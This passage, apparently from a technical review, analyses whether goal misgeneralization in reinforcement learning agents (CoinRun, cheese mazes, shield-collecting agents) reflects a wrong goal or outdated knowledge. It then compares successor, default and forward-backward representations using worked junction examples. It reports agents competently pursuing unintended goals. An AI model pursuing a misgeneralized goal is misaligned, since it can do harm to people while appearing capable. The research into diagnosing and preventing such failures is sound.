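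Langosco and colleagues studied their agents' value estimates as well as their behavior. Each agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was made permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent through it and further right in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is not clear that the agent had one goal. Because a critic outputs only total value, its high estimate near the wall could come from reward attached to the wall or from a prediction that a coin would be there.

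Their formal definition also relies on behavior alone. A path meets it if an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce that path than an unoptimized policy would, and if the path earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid, this test correctly separated an agent that went to the goal's old location from one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. But the candidate explanations were all rewards for reaching a particular square, so an agent that wanted the right thing but expected it in the wrong square would count as wanting that square.

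*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition. A model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behavior is consistent with a different goal. The definition explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

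Under this definition, the junction agent with correct rewards and old occupancies can be a case of goal misgeneralization. Suppose the intended goal is always to collect the most reward according to a posted list, and the list changes after training to favor Y. The agent goes to C, as it would if its goal were to reach C, and a single replayed move is enough to make it enter. The classification describes this behavior correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent's internal goal was at fault, because its reward weights match the new list exactly.

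The same doubt applies to two of Shah and colleagues' examples. In one, an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. It may have come to value shields, or it may have valued only apples and safety but continued to predict monsters.

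In the other example, an agent that is still learning cuts down nearly all the trees, which then grow back very slowly. Shah and colleagues describe its goal at that point as somewhere between cutting sustainably and cutting as fast as possible. But until then the agent had been too unskilled to make trees scarce, so it had little chance to learn that scarce trees grow back slowly. An agent that wanted the most wood in the long run could make the same mistake out of ignorance.

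Later studies cover more agents and environments but make the same kind of measurement. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner. They recorded how much reward the agents earned under the true goal and under the substitute goal of reaching the corner. With ordinary training, agents pursued the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that select mazes in which the agent falls far short of the best possible reward needed only 1%, and some needed less. This is good evidence about how to prevent the failure, but it cannot identify the fault, because a maze with the cheese elsewhere corrects both an agent that values the corner and one that expects cheese there.

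Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, many of them on one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes per pair, and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. For agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although training did not require this.

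They also found that the values agents learned in the first stage persisted after the second. Policy dependence matters most for this finding. An agent could keep going to its first object because it still attaches reward to that object, or because its occupancies still describe the old policy, as in the junction after the swap. Counting which object an agent reaches cannot distinguish these explanations. Brown and Young define preferences by these counts, and their model of how preferences develop predicts the counts well but doesn't show what the agent stores.

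These four studies recorded paths, scores, choices and, in one case, a critic's output, but none measured an agent's predicted occupancies. Most of their agents learned a policy directly and had no separate occupancy factor. A study could test whether knowledge carried over and the goal did not by training agents with successor features on the cheese mazes, saving a copy of the policy, and moving the cheese. The claim would hold if the agents still correctly predicted how often that policy reaches the cheese and the corner, correctly predicted where their untaken moves lead, and assigned reward to the corner. If they predicted that the cheese was in the corner, the error would be in their knowledge. If the occupancy and reward factors were both correct and replanning sent the agents to the cheese, the error would be in the cached policy.

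*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that capability failures and goal failures are hard to separate in planning agents, though it calls the distinction a sensible abstraction for describing behavior. Its agents propose target states and estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting false estimates reduces both kinds of failure, because each estimate depends on how the agent itself would get to the target, and more accurate estimates make the agent less likely to choose bad targets.

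The distinction is clearest for an agent with a one-step transition model and a separate reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses such an agent to explain why the distinction matters. Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent, but if its reward model is biased, it will plan more competently toward the wrong goal. The two parts are separate here because the transition model contains no policy. The argument does not apply directly if an occupancy factor replaces the transition model, because better predictions for the cached policy do not make the agent better at finding a new one.

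### Competence as evidence of knowledge

A defender of these studies can answer that the studies do not need the split. The CoinRun agent gets past enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen, which it could hardly do without some grasp of how the game works. If it then runs past the coin, its knowledge is evidently not the problem.

The strongest support for this reply is Richens and colleagues' proof that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain an approximate model of the transitions. Their theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain length, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with length. Cifuentes weakens this assumption to competence at goals that offer a choice between just two sequences of steps. There are far fewer of these, and the recovered model is also more accurate for long goals.

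But the theorem covers agents that succeed at many goals, and the CoinRun agent pursues one. The theorem also takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues point out that their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal, while inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the world model. In a suspected case of goal misgeneralization the goal is unknown, so an observer who infers that the agent has the wrong goal by assuming its knowledge is good cannot then cite its behavior as proof of that knowledge.

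An agent can be competent at many goals and still have gaps in its knowledge of the world. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited skill need not have learned about rare transitions. They also show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one, because adapting can depend on knowing which of two linked variables causes the other. Moving the coin changes the environment. If coins were always next to the end wall, an agent could do well at every goal without learning that the wall does not produce them.

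The reply is right about the part of the world that the agent's behavior uses. An agent that clears new obstacles level after level has learned how jumping works, and researchers can conclude this without measuring occupancies. This evidence is also enough to support Langosco and colleagues' practical warning that an agent heading competently for the wrong place can do more harm than one that gets stuck. But it doesn't show what the agent knows about actions it never takes, or what it expects to find at the end of the level, and the claim that only the goal failed depends on both.

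## Predicting occupancy under one fixed reference policy

A stored occupancy factor misleads an agent after a change of goal because it describes a policy the agent learned for the old goal. One remedy is to predict visits under a reference policy that stays the same whatever the goal. An engineer would then always know which policy the predictions are based on, and moving a reward could not make them wrong. But to choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it also chose well later, and no single policy chooses well for every goal.

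### Choosing as if later choices were random

The simplest reference policy takes every available action with equal probability. Let π^d be this default policy and P^d the one-step model averaged over it. The table (I − γP^d)⁻¹ is the random-walk SR. It depends on the layout of the world, the actions available and the discount factor, so two agents with different goals in the same world would store the same table.

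The junction agent stayed out when it assumed random later choices, because entering was then worth 4.05 and staying out 4.5. With the random-walk SR, it stays out wherever the reward of 10 is, because it always values entering at 0.405 times the sum of the rewards at X and Y. In the three-part split, the policy part for entering is −4.05 in both cases, so the error is always present but no longer depends on the agent's past goals.

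A planner should enter if the larger of the two rewards is more than about 1.1 times the reward at C. The random-walk agent enters only if the sum of the two rewards is more than about 2.2 times the reward at C. Under the random-walk SR, a penalty also lowers the value of entering even if it is behind a door the agent would never choose. With 10 at X and −10 at Y, that value is 0.

Choosing actions with equal probability can also favor one outcome over another. If B had a third action that also led to X, a random walk would go to X two-thirds of the time. The agent would then value entering at 5.4 with the 10 at X and at 2.7 with the 10 at Y, so it would enter only when the 10 was at X. *Successor Representation Active Inference* (2022) describes an agent that computes its SR once, for a fixed default policy chosen heuristically, and warns that this choice can strongly affect the agent's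 values and behavior.

Assuming random later choices does no harm in some problems. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, in its setting, always taking the action with the highest value under a uniformly random policy is optimal. A language model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if its answer is correct, so an action's value is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later choice is random. If that value is above zero, a correct answer can still be reached after the action. Because each action has only one possible result, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action never loses that possibility. The junction is harder because its prizes differ in size. Value under a random policy combines a prize's size with the chance of reaching it at random, so a large prize that the agent could reliably reach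 may be valued no higher than a smaller one that is easier to reach by chance.

The random-walk SR passes even the junction's policy test, in which X holds 4 and Y rises from 0 to 10. It gives entering a value of 1.62 before the change and 5.67 after it, so an agent using it correctly stays out at first and then enters. An agent can therefore pass the test without working out its later choices. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, point out that the random-walk SR also solves both phases of the policy revaluation task they simulated, though for any fixed policy one can build a similar task that defeats it.

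### Averaging over many tasks

A reference table can also come from purposeful behavior. Yu and Lengyel find the best policy for each of a set of training goals in one maze and average the SRs of those policies. They call the result the expected SR.

In the junction example, averaging would not help. Suppose one training task has the 10 at X and another has it at Y. The first task's table has 0.81 for X after "enter" and the second's has 0.81 for Y, so the average has 0.405 for each, the same as for a random walk. An agent that multiplied this average by the rewards would stay out, although both training policies entered. If three training tasks in four had the 10 at X, the agent would value entering at about 6.1 for a 10 at X and about 2.0 for a 10 at Y, so the average still depends on how often each goal appeared in training.

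Yu and Lengyel avoid this problem because their agents use each row as a description of a state instead of multiplying it by rewards. The agents then learn the values of actions for the new goal from experience, so a good table for this purpose makes that learning fast.

Their main proposal, the hierarchical SR, adds options, which are courses of action that last several steps, such as "walk to the doorway of the next room". An option consists of the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. A high-level policy μ chooses among options and ordinary single actions. The best single steps may differ between two goals in the next room, but the agent can start toward either goal with the same option.

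To compute the table, Yu and Lengyel divide future visits into those during the chosen option and those after it. Let B(s,s') be the expected discounted visits to s' during the option that μ chooses in s, and let G(s,s') be the discounted probability that the option ends in s'. The hierarchical SR, H, then satisfies

H = B + GH, and therefore H = (I − G)⁻¹B.

Suppose an option passes through three squares, including the present one, and stops at a doorway on the third step. With γ = 0.9, its row of B contains 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the three squares, and its row of G contains 0.729 for the doorway. The row of H is the row of B plus 0.729 times the doorway's row of H. If μ used only single actions, B would be the identity matrix, G would be γP^μ, and H would be the ordinary SR.

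The options come from the random-walk SR. Each of its main eigenvectors assigns a number to every state, and these numbers vary smoothly across the maze. An option's policy earns an artificial reward for moving to states with higher numbers, and the option stops where no further gain is possible. This step uses no task reward. Yu and Lengyel then find the best μ for each training goal, compute H for each, and average the results. They also test a version without averaging, which the agent updates as it learns.

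They used this second version in the earlier four-room test, where the SR reorganized after the goal changed. The shortest routes from the start to the two goals were 10 and 18 steps. They ran each kind of agent 20 times, and all agents could use the same eight options. A comparison agent represented each state by a separate label, which carries no information about where the state leads. Both kinds of SR helped with the second goal compared with this agent, and the hierarchical SR transferred significantly better than the ordinary one (p = 0.008).

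The hierarchical SR also changed less between the goals (p < 0.001), measured by the squared differences between the two tables divided by the squared entries of the first. After training on the first goal, both kinds of table could reproduce the best values for that goal equally well, but the hierarchical table was better at reproducing those for the second goal, which the agent had not yet seen. It had therefore kept more information useful for other goals.

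However, a table that stays the same across goals can still be poor for learning. In another experiment, Yu and Lengyel built the tables in advance, so the random-walk SR was the same for every goal. Agents that used its rows to describe squares still learned poorly, while agents that used its main eigenvectors did well. Yu and Lengyel explain that squares in the same room are hard to tell apart because their rows in an ordinary SR are nearly identical. The hierarchical SR separates these squares better, so its advantage in transfer may come partly from clearer descriptions and not only from weaker policy dependence.

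Yu and Lengyel call their map "policy-agnostic", but μ appears in both B and G. In the junction example, if an option went from A to B and stopped there, μ would still determine the choice of door, and the entries for X and Y would still change when the rewards swapped. Options can make the shared part of two journeys more stable, but not the part where they differ.

The transfer tests all used small mazes with a table entry for every state. The strongest results came from agents that already had options from earlier exposure to a maze whose walls stayed the same. The advantage remained when agents had to construct their options while learning (p = 0.026), using a method that Yu and Lengyel describe as simple and heuristic. If the walls moved, the agent would have to revise both its options and its table.

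### A penalty that makes the best values linear

Linear reinforcement learning also predicts visits under a fixed default policy, but it uses these predictions to calculate the values of good choices. It changes the problem slightly by penalizing the agent for departing from the default policy, with larger penalties for larger departures. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, showed that this penalty turns the search for the best policy into a linear equation. Piray and Daw applied the idea to the brain and named the stored table the default representation (DR).

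The basic version drops discounting and assumes that every episode ends in one of a set of terminal states. It also assumes that each action leads to a known next state, so choosing an action amounts to choosing s'. At each step the agent receives r(s) minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its policy and the default,

KL(π‖π^d) = Σ_s' π(s'|s) ln[π(s'|s)/π^d(s'|s)].

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If the default gives two actions equal probability and the agent always takes one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The constant λ converts it into units of reward.

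The best value of a non-terminal state is then

v(s) = r(s) + max_π Σ_s' π(s'|s) {v(s') − λ ln[π(s'|s)/π^d(s'|s)]}.

One can move v(s') inside the logarithm by writing it as λ ln exp(v(s')/λ). Now define

c(s) = Σ_s' π^d(s'|s) exp(v(s')/λ), and q(s'|s) = π^d(s'|s) exp(v(s')/λ)/c(s).

Dividing by c(s) makes q a probability distribution, and the sum to be maximized becomes

λ ln c(s) − λ KL(π‖q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore q, which takes the default probabilities and raises those of actions that lead to high-valued states. The maximum is λ ln c(s), so v(s) = r(s) + λ ln c(s). Dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives

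exp(v(s)/λ) = exp(r(s)/λ) Σ_s' π^d(s'|s) exp(v(s')/λ).

The maximum has disappeared, and the unknown quantities exp(v/λ) enter only as a weighted sum. Let N stand for the non-terminal states and T for the terminal ones, whose values are simply their rewards. Collecting the unknowns on one side gives

exp(v_N/λ) = Z_NN P^d_NT exp(r_T/λ), where Z = [diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P^d]⁻¹.

Z is the DR, and diag(…) is a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Z_NN is the part of Z for non-terminal states, and P^d_NT contains the default probabilities of moving directly from each non-terminal state to each terminal state. The terminal rewards appear only in the last factor, so the agent can compute Z once and reuse it whenever those rewards change. Todorov compares the work to half a step of policy iteration, because the agent solves one set of linear equations without repeatedly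 improving and evaluating a policy. He obtained linear equations for every standard way of adding up future costs except discounting.

The DR is closely related to the random-walk SR. If every non-terminal state has the same cost k, Z_NN equals exp(−k/λ) times the SR of the default policy among those states, with a discount factor of exp(−k/λ). Behavior differs because linear reinforcement learning uses the table differently, averaging the exponentials of rewards and then taking a logarithm.

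This difference is enough to solve the junction example. Without discounting, a random-walk SR averages 10 and 0 in B and gets 5, the same as the reward at C. With λ = 1 and an even default, linear reinforcement learning averages exp(10), about 22,026, and exp(0), which is 1. The logarithm of that average is 9.31. This is the full reward of 10 minus a penalty of about 0.69 for reliably choosing one door. The probability of entering is

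exp(9.31)/(exp(9.31) + exp(5)),

or about 0.99. Swapping the rewards of X and Y does not change the average, so the agent enters just as often, and its policy in B now favors the other door.

| λ | Value of B | Probability of entering | Probability of the better door in B | Average reward from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.31 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 8.03 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 8.41 |
| 10 | 6.20 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 6.22 |
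| very large | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

As λ approaches zero, the agent approaches exact planning, and as λ grows, it approaches the default policy. Only the size of the rewards relative to λ matters, so halving every reward has the same effect on behavior as doubling λ.

The penalty also limits how far the values can be wrong. An agent that follows the best path exactly incurs a penalty of λ ln(1/p) for each action, where p is the action's default probability. The value from linear reinforcement learning therefore lies between the best achievable reward and that reward minus the sum of these penalties. If the default policy chooses evenly between two actions and λ = 1, the error is at most 0.69 per step. This is small compared with the gap between 10 and 5, but it can reverse a close decision. If X held 5.5 and C held 5, the agent would value B at 4.81 and enter it only 45% of the time.

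Making λ tiny only partly solves the problem, because the exponentials become too large or too small to represent. With a reward of 10 and λ = 0.01, the agent would need to compute exp(1000), which is beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. Piray and Daw expect the brain to face a similar limit, since neurons can fire only so fast and so precisely.

In practice, a wide range of λ values can avoid both problems. Todorov used the method to find shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers, with a random walk as the default. He kept the penalty at full strength and gave each step a reward of −40, which has the same effect as a small λ. The method ran about five times as fast as a standard exact method, and rounding its path lengths down to whole numbers gave the correct length for every router.

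### Tests of replanning

Piray and Daw tested how much the penalty reduces accuracy on a seven-level decision tree. Each state had two successors and a random cost between 0 and 10, and the agent had to find the path to the bottom with the lowest total cost. They compared linear reinforcement learning with exact planning and with agents that planned exactly for one to six levels and used the average value of everything below. The agent that planned one level ahead was equivalent to the random-walk SR. Over 100 random trees, linear reinforcement learning with a uniform default policy came close to the lowest possible cost. Piray and Daw cite the same simulation as an example of a problem on which the random-walk SR fails.

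The model also found a shortest route between every pair of locations in a 10 × 10 maze. It used one DR for all the routes, with a small correction to make each destination a terminal state.

A simulation of latent learning followed a 1949 experiment in which rats foraged in a maze with two rewarding boxes and then received a shock in one of them. On their next trial, the rats avoided the path to that box. The model did the same after the reward in that box changed from 5 to −5, with no change to the DR. It also passed the policy revaluation test, both with a uniform default policy and with one learned during training.

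In the castle game, people adapted less often when the new reward required a different choice in a later room. Linear reinforcement learning with an even default doesn't predict this difference, because only the rewards in the final rooms matter, not which doors people used before. It could reproduce the difference if the default favored the doors people had used in training. Piray and Daw suggest that a learned default explains occasional failures to replan, but the table would then depend on earlier goals.

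The proposal that the brain stores something like a DR draws on evidence from grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, the cells' firing patterns changed when walls formed a hairpin maze, but not when rats were trained to run the same hairpin route in an open space. An SR learned from the rats' behavior should have changed in both cases, while a table for a fixed default policy should change only when the walls do. The result supports a map that is stable across policies, but it does not show that animals use the map to compute values as the model proposes.

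### The choice of default policy

An agent that uses the DR can depart from its default policy, but the default still constrains its choices. An action with a default probability of zero carries an infinite penalty, so the agent can never take it. The agent takes an action with a small default probability only if the reward is large enough.

Suppose the junction agent has practiced with the 10 at X for so long that its default in B is to take x 999 times in 1,000. Its default in A is still even, and λ = 1. After the rewards of X and Y swap, reliably taking y would carry a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, leaving only 3.1 of the 10. Staying out is worth 5, so the agent stays out about 87% of the time. It makes the same mistake as the agent with the cached policy, even though its rewards are up to date and its knowledge of the doors is correct. Here, however, a larger reward at Y or a smaller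 λ would correct the mistake.

Piray and Daw simulated such a default in an environment with four rooms. During 1,000 practice episodes with one goal, each move an agent made became slightly more likely under its default. Agents with this practiced default then did better than agents whose default gave all moves equal probability when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when it moved to another room, because they tended to enter the old room first. The results combine 1,000 simulations.

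The penalty is smallest when the default policy is already close to the best policy for the next goal. An agent whose goals tend to be similar therefore has good reason to learn its default from its own behavior, but doing so also lets old goals affect the table. Piray and Daw use this bias to explain habits and slips of action. They write that in the ordinary SR, "goal information, in practice, inseparably infects the map". A DR with a learned default has a milder form of the same problem. An engineer who wants to rule it out has to fix the default in advance and check that training does not change it.

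### Rewards inside the table

Even with a fixed default, Z contains some rewards. Its formula includes r for every state, and only the terminal rewards drop out of the part that the agent reuses. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, show this by writing each entry as a sum over all paths from s to s':

Z(s,s') = Σ_paths P^d(path) exp(r(path)/λ),

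where P^d(path) is the probability of the path under the default policy and r(path) is the total reward along it. In the ordinary SR, the same sum has γ raised to the number of steps in place of the exponential.

In the junction example, A and B have no reward, and Z(A,B) is 0.5, the probability of moving from A to B under an even default policy. If B instead has a reward of −2 and λ = 1, the only path from A to B has a weight of exp(−2), and Z(A,B) falls to about 0.07, although the doors and the default policy have not changed. Depending on the task, the −2 could represent a fact about the world, such as the battery power a robot needs to climb a ramp, or part of the goal, such as an instruction to keep out of a room where people are working.

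Tse and colleagues treat this mixture as an advantage. They tested agents in four mazes where each step carried a penalty of 1, certain tiles carried a penalty of 20, and the shortest route to the goal crossed those tiles. They computed the main eigenvector of the SR and of the DR under a random policy, and used each to give agents extra rewards for progress. Across 50 runs, agents using the DR went around the high-penalty tiles, while those using the SR took the shortest route. In mazes without such tiles, the two worked about equally well. In a related test of exploration, agents using the DR earned more reward on average but visited slightly fewer places.

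The drawback appears when a cost built into the table changes. Suppose the cost at B disappears, while X holds 6 and C still holds 5. With λ = 1, the agent enters only 16% of the time if it uses the old Z, compared with 58% if it updates Z. An ordinary SR would not need an update here. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a stored DR gives correct values for new rewards only if the changes are confined to terminal states.

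They extend the DR to features in a way that makes the division explicit. They write exp(r/λ) for each terminal state as φ·w, and define its default features ζ as φ. After a move from a non-terminal state s to s' with reward r, the agent makes the correction

ζ(s) ← ζ(s) + α[exp(r/λ)ζ(s') − ζ(s)].

For non-terminal states, the product ζ(s)·w then gives exp(v(s)/λ) for any terminal rewards that the features can express. The agent need not know the transition probabilities, but it must follow the default policy while learning or correct for following a different one. The learning rule for ζ includes the reward, unlike the rule for the SR. Tse and colleagues state that default features "consider non-terminal rewards as part of the environment dynamics".

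Default features were extremely effective at finding good policies in a four-room maze as the rewards at its four goal states changed. Successor features from a limited number of earlier policies did less well. Tse and colleagues note that successor features can handle reward changes in any state, so this task did not test their main strength.

A single entry of the DR is ambiguous to an engineer looking for a fault. A Z(A,B) of 0.07 could mean that B has a low reward, or that the default policy rarely goes there. An accurate full table resolves the ambiguity, because its inverse is diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P^d. The default probabilities for any non-terminal state add up to 1, so that state's row of the inverse adds up to exp(−r/λ) − 1. In the example, B's row contains 7.39 for B and −0.5 each for X and Y, which add up to 6.39 and give a reward of −2. The engineer can therefore separate the stored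 rewards from the stored transitions, provided λ is known and the errors in the table are small.

*The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) uses a more compact version that stores only the product Z_NN P^d_NT, which has one column for each terminal state. In the original junction example, the row for A contains 0.5 for C and 0.25 each for X and Y. The row would be the same if A led directly to the three end states with those probabilities, so one cannot tell from it that the agent must pass through B. The product is still enough to calculate values under new terminal rewards. In a four-room maze, the method performed about as well as default features and better than successor features.

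### Choice, chance and changed transitions

The DR also has a limitation unrelated to reward. Like P^π, P^d does not show whether the agent or chance decides between X and Y in B, and linear reinforcement learning assumes that the agent does. If both doors in B led to X or Y with equal probability, entering B would be worth only 5 on average, but with λ = 1 the agent would still value B at 9.31.

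Piray and Daw give a similar example. One action leads to a state where every further action yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the other leads to a state with a higher average value. Their model assigns the gamble a higher value because it computes values as if the agent could choose the 10. To handle chance approximately, they first compute the best next-state probabilities as if the agent had full control, then find the policy that comes closest to them. This works on a standard laboratory task where each first choice leads to its usual destination 70% of the time, but it does not prevent the mistake with the gamble. Tse and colleagues define a version of the DR with separate rows for actions. Their formula still averages the exponentials over chance outcomes before taking the logarithm, so it would also give the gamble a value of about 9.3.

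Finally, a DR becomes outdated when the world changes, just as an SR does. Piray and Daw correct the table without computing it again from the beginning. Suppose only the transitions from state j have changed. Let d be the new row j of diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P^d minus the old one, and m the column for j in the old table Z₀. The new table is

Z = Z₀ − m(dZ₀)/(1 + dm).

In the junction example, if the path from A to B closes so that the agent can only go to C, this correction changes Z(A,B) from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the entries for B unchanged. The same formula applies when the reward of a non-terminal state changes. With this correction, the model took the detour in a simulation of the classic barrier experiment.

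One can correct an SR in almost the same way, but the corrected SR would still describe the old policy in the changed world. With a fixed default policy, the agent can immediately find the new best route from the corrected table. But to correct the table, the agent must know which one-step transitions have changed, and the table alone does not contain that information.

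## Predicting occupancy for many policies

The default representation fixes one policy in advance and penalizes the agent for departing from it. An agent can avoid this penalty by storing occupancies for several policies and choosing among them once it knows the goal. Each stored prediction still depends on a policy, but an engineer can tell which one. It then matters how many policies the predictions cover and whether any part of the predictions is the same for all policies.

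### A library of past policies

Barreto and colleagues keep the successor features of every policy that the agent has learned on earlier tasks. When new reward weights w arrive, the agent computes the value of each action under each old policy i as ψ^i(s,a)·w, and follows the rule

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^i(s,a)·w.

Generalized policy improvement chooses the action that would be worth most if the agent followed one of its old policies afterwards. It is called "generalized" because with only one old policy, it is the ordinary policy improvement step. Successor features make this rule practical by reducing the evaluation of each old policy on a new task to a multiplication. Without them, the effort would usually be better spent learning a better policy.

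If every estimated value is within ε of the true value, then for every state and action

Q^π(s,a) ≥ max_i Q^i(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as the best old one from every state. It can be better than all of them because it can follow different old policies in different rooms. Errors in the estimates weaken this guarantee, especially when γ is close to 1. An ε of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2 when γ = 0.9 and up to 20 when γ = 0.99.

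With only "enter, then x" in its library, the junction agent still stays out after the swap. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the old policy would also have earned nothing from A, although the best policy earns 8.1. If the library also contains "enter, then y", the agent values entering at the larger of 0 and 8.1, so it enters and takes y in B. Two tables also work when X and Y both have a reward of 1, a case where no single table worked, because the agent takes the maximum of the two values, both 0.81, instead of their sum.

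The rule chooses only one action freely, because it assumes that the agent will then follow a single old policy. If X had two more doors, p and q, and every policy in the library took p, the agent could not account for a reward behind q until it reached X. With 20 two-way choices in different states, there are more than a million deterministic policies, though a library rarely needs them all. If the only reward is at a single goal, one policy per possible goal is enough, but rewards scattered along the way can require many more.

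Madarasz argues that a library can also lead the agent to choose the wrong policy. A policy that takes the agent straight to a square beside the new goal may have a value of 0 on the new task because it never reaches the goal itself. A policy that sends the agent wandering over half the maze reaches the goal occasionally, so it gets a higher value and is chosen, although it is less useful. Madarasz therefore groups tasks by their rewards. For each place, the agent averages the rewards it collected shortly before and after being there, and tasks with similar averages share one successor map. The agent keeps a probability for each map, updates them as rewards come in, and samples a map at every step to choose its action.

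In the main test, the start and goal moved every 20 trials in a maze with inner walls. The agents were given the new rewards, so they only had to find the route. With four maps, the clustering agent needed fewer total steps than an agent using generalized policy improvement with four maps, even when each had its best settings. It also beat an agent with a single SR and one with a separate map for each quarter of the maze. The generalized policy improvement agent did worse with ten maps than with four, so its disadvantage did not come from having too few maps. These results concern transfer, and each map still describes behavior learned for a group of goals. The agent also uses rewards to decide which map applies.

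### The policy as an input

A single network can replace the library if it takes a description of the policy as an input. Such a predictor is policy-conditioned. Carvalho and colleagues present this as a way around the fact that successor features are defined for one particular policy. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, describe each policy by reward weights z for which it is optimal, and write

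Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w.

The weights w define the current task, while z identifies the policy that the agent will follow after its first action. Earlier networks that took a task as input used one vector for both. Rewards can serve as labels for policies because every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that penalizes every action the policy would not take. But rewards that are weighted sums of a few features can label only some policies.

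In the junction example, let the three features record arrival at C, X and Y. The old goal is z_old = (5, 10, 0), and the new one is z_new = (5, 0, 10). Under the new rewards, w = (5, 0, 10), so that

ψ(A,enter,z_old)·w = 0, and ψ(A,enter,z_new)·w = 8.1.

The world and the rewards are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the policy. To see this with an ordinary SR, an engineer would have to train or compute a second table, but here they only need to change one input. The occupancies still depend on the policy, since the entry for X is 0.81 under one label and 0 under the other.

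Borsa and colleagues let the agent apply generalized policy improvement to any set of labels. With only the new task's weights w in the set, the agent relies entirely on the network generalizing to that task, while with only the training tasks, it uses the network as a library of policies learned for those tasks. Their bound on the agent's loss extends Barreto and colleagues' earlier bound to any such set. Adding w to the set removes the term for the distance to the nearest known task, but it can increase the error in ψ if training never included similar weights.

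For instance, suppose every training goal placed more reward at X than at Y. The network then never had to predict a visit to Y after "enter". Because the training goals were so limited, it may still predict 0.81 at X when it receives z_new, and the agent would then stay out, as it did with the cached policy.

Even within the training range, occupancies are harder to generalize than values. As the weight of Y rises past that of X, the correct occupancy of X drops abruptly from 0.81 to 0, while the value of entering, which is 0.81 times the larger weight, changes continuously. Suppose a network smooths over the drop and predicts an occupancy of 0.405 for each state when the weights are 9 for X and 10 for Y. The estimated value of entering is then about 7.7 instead of 8.1, a small error. But if the engineer uses the same predictions to estimate what this policy would earn with 20 at Y and nothing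 at X, the result is 8.1 instead of 16.2.

The training rule can add a similar problem. The rule in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) minimizes

(ψ(s,a,z)·z − φ(s')·z − γψ(s',π_z(s'),z)·z)².

Like the value-based training described earlier, this rule leaves some entries of ψ unconstrained. For the label (5, 10, 0), the entry for Y is unconstrained, so using the same vector with w = (5, 0, 10) can give a meaningless answer. Comparing whole vectors avoids this because every entry has its own target. In the more recent agents of Chua and colleagues, ψ takes the current reward weights as an input and also learns from an error in value, so the goal affects it in two ways.

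### Forward and backward vectors

Universal successor features still need features from somewhere. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn them together with the predictions. Their forward-backward (FB) representation has a vector F for each state, action and label z, and a vector B for each state and action, such that

M^z(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)·B(s',a') ρ(s',a').

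M^z gives the occupancies under the policy π_z, and ρ(s',a') is the share of the training data in which the agent took a' in s'. In each state s, π_z takes the action a with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

To pursue a new reward r, the agent averages r times B over the training data:

z_r = Σ r(s',a') B(s',a') ρ(s',a').

Multiplying the occupancies under π_z by the rewards then gives F(s,a,z)·z_r. When z = z_r, this product is the true value of each action under π_z, and π_z always takes the action with the highest value. The policy is therefore optimal, because it is greedy with respect to its own values. The agent only has to average over data and compare actions, without any planning.

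During training, the method draws z at random from a fixed distribution. For a recorded move from s to s₁ by action a, it moves the prediction F(s,a,z)·B(s',a') toward γF(s₁,a₁,z)·B(s',a'). Here a₁ is the action π_z takes in s₁, and (s',a') is another pair drawn from the data. A separate term raises F(s,a,z)·B(s,a) to count the present visit. The method receives no reward, but each random z acts as an invented goal. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls this training "pseudo reward-free", to distinguish it from methods that predict occupancies without maximizing any reward.

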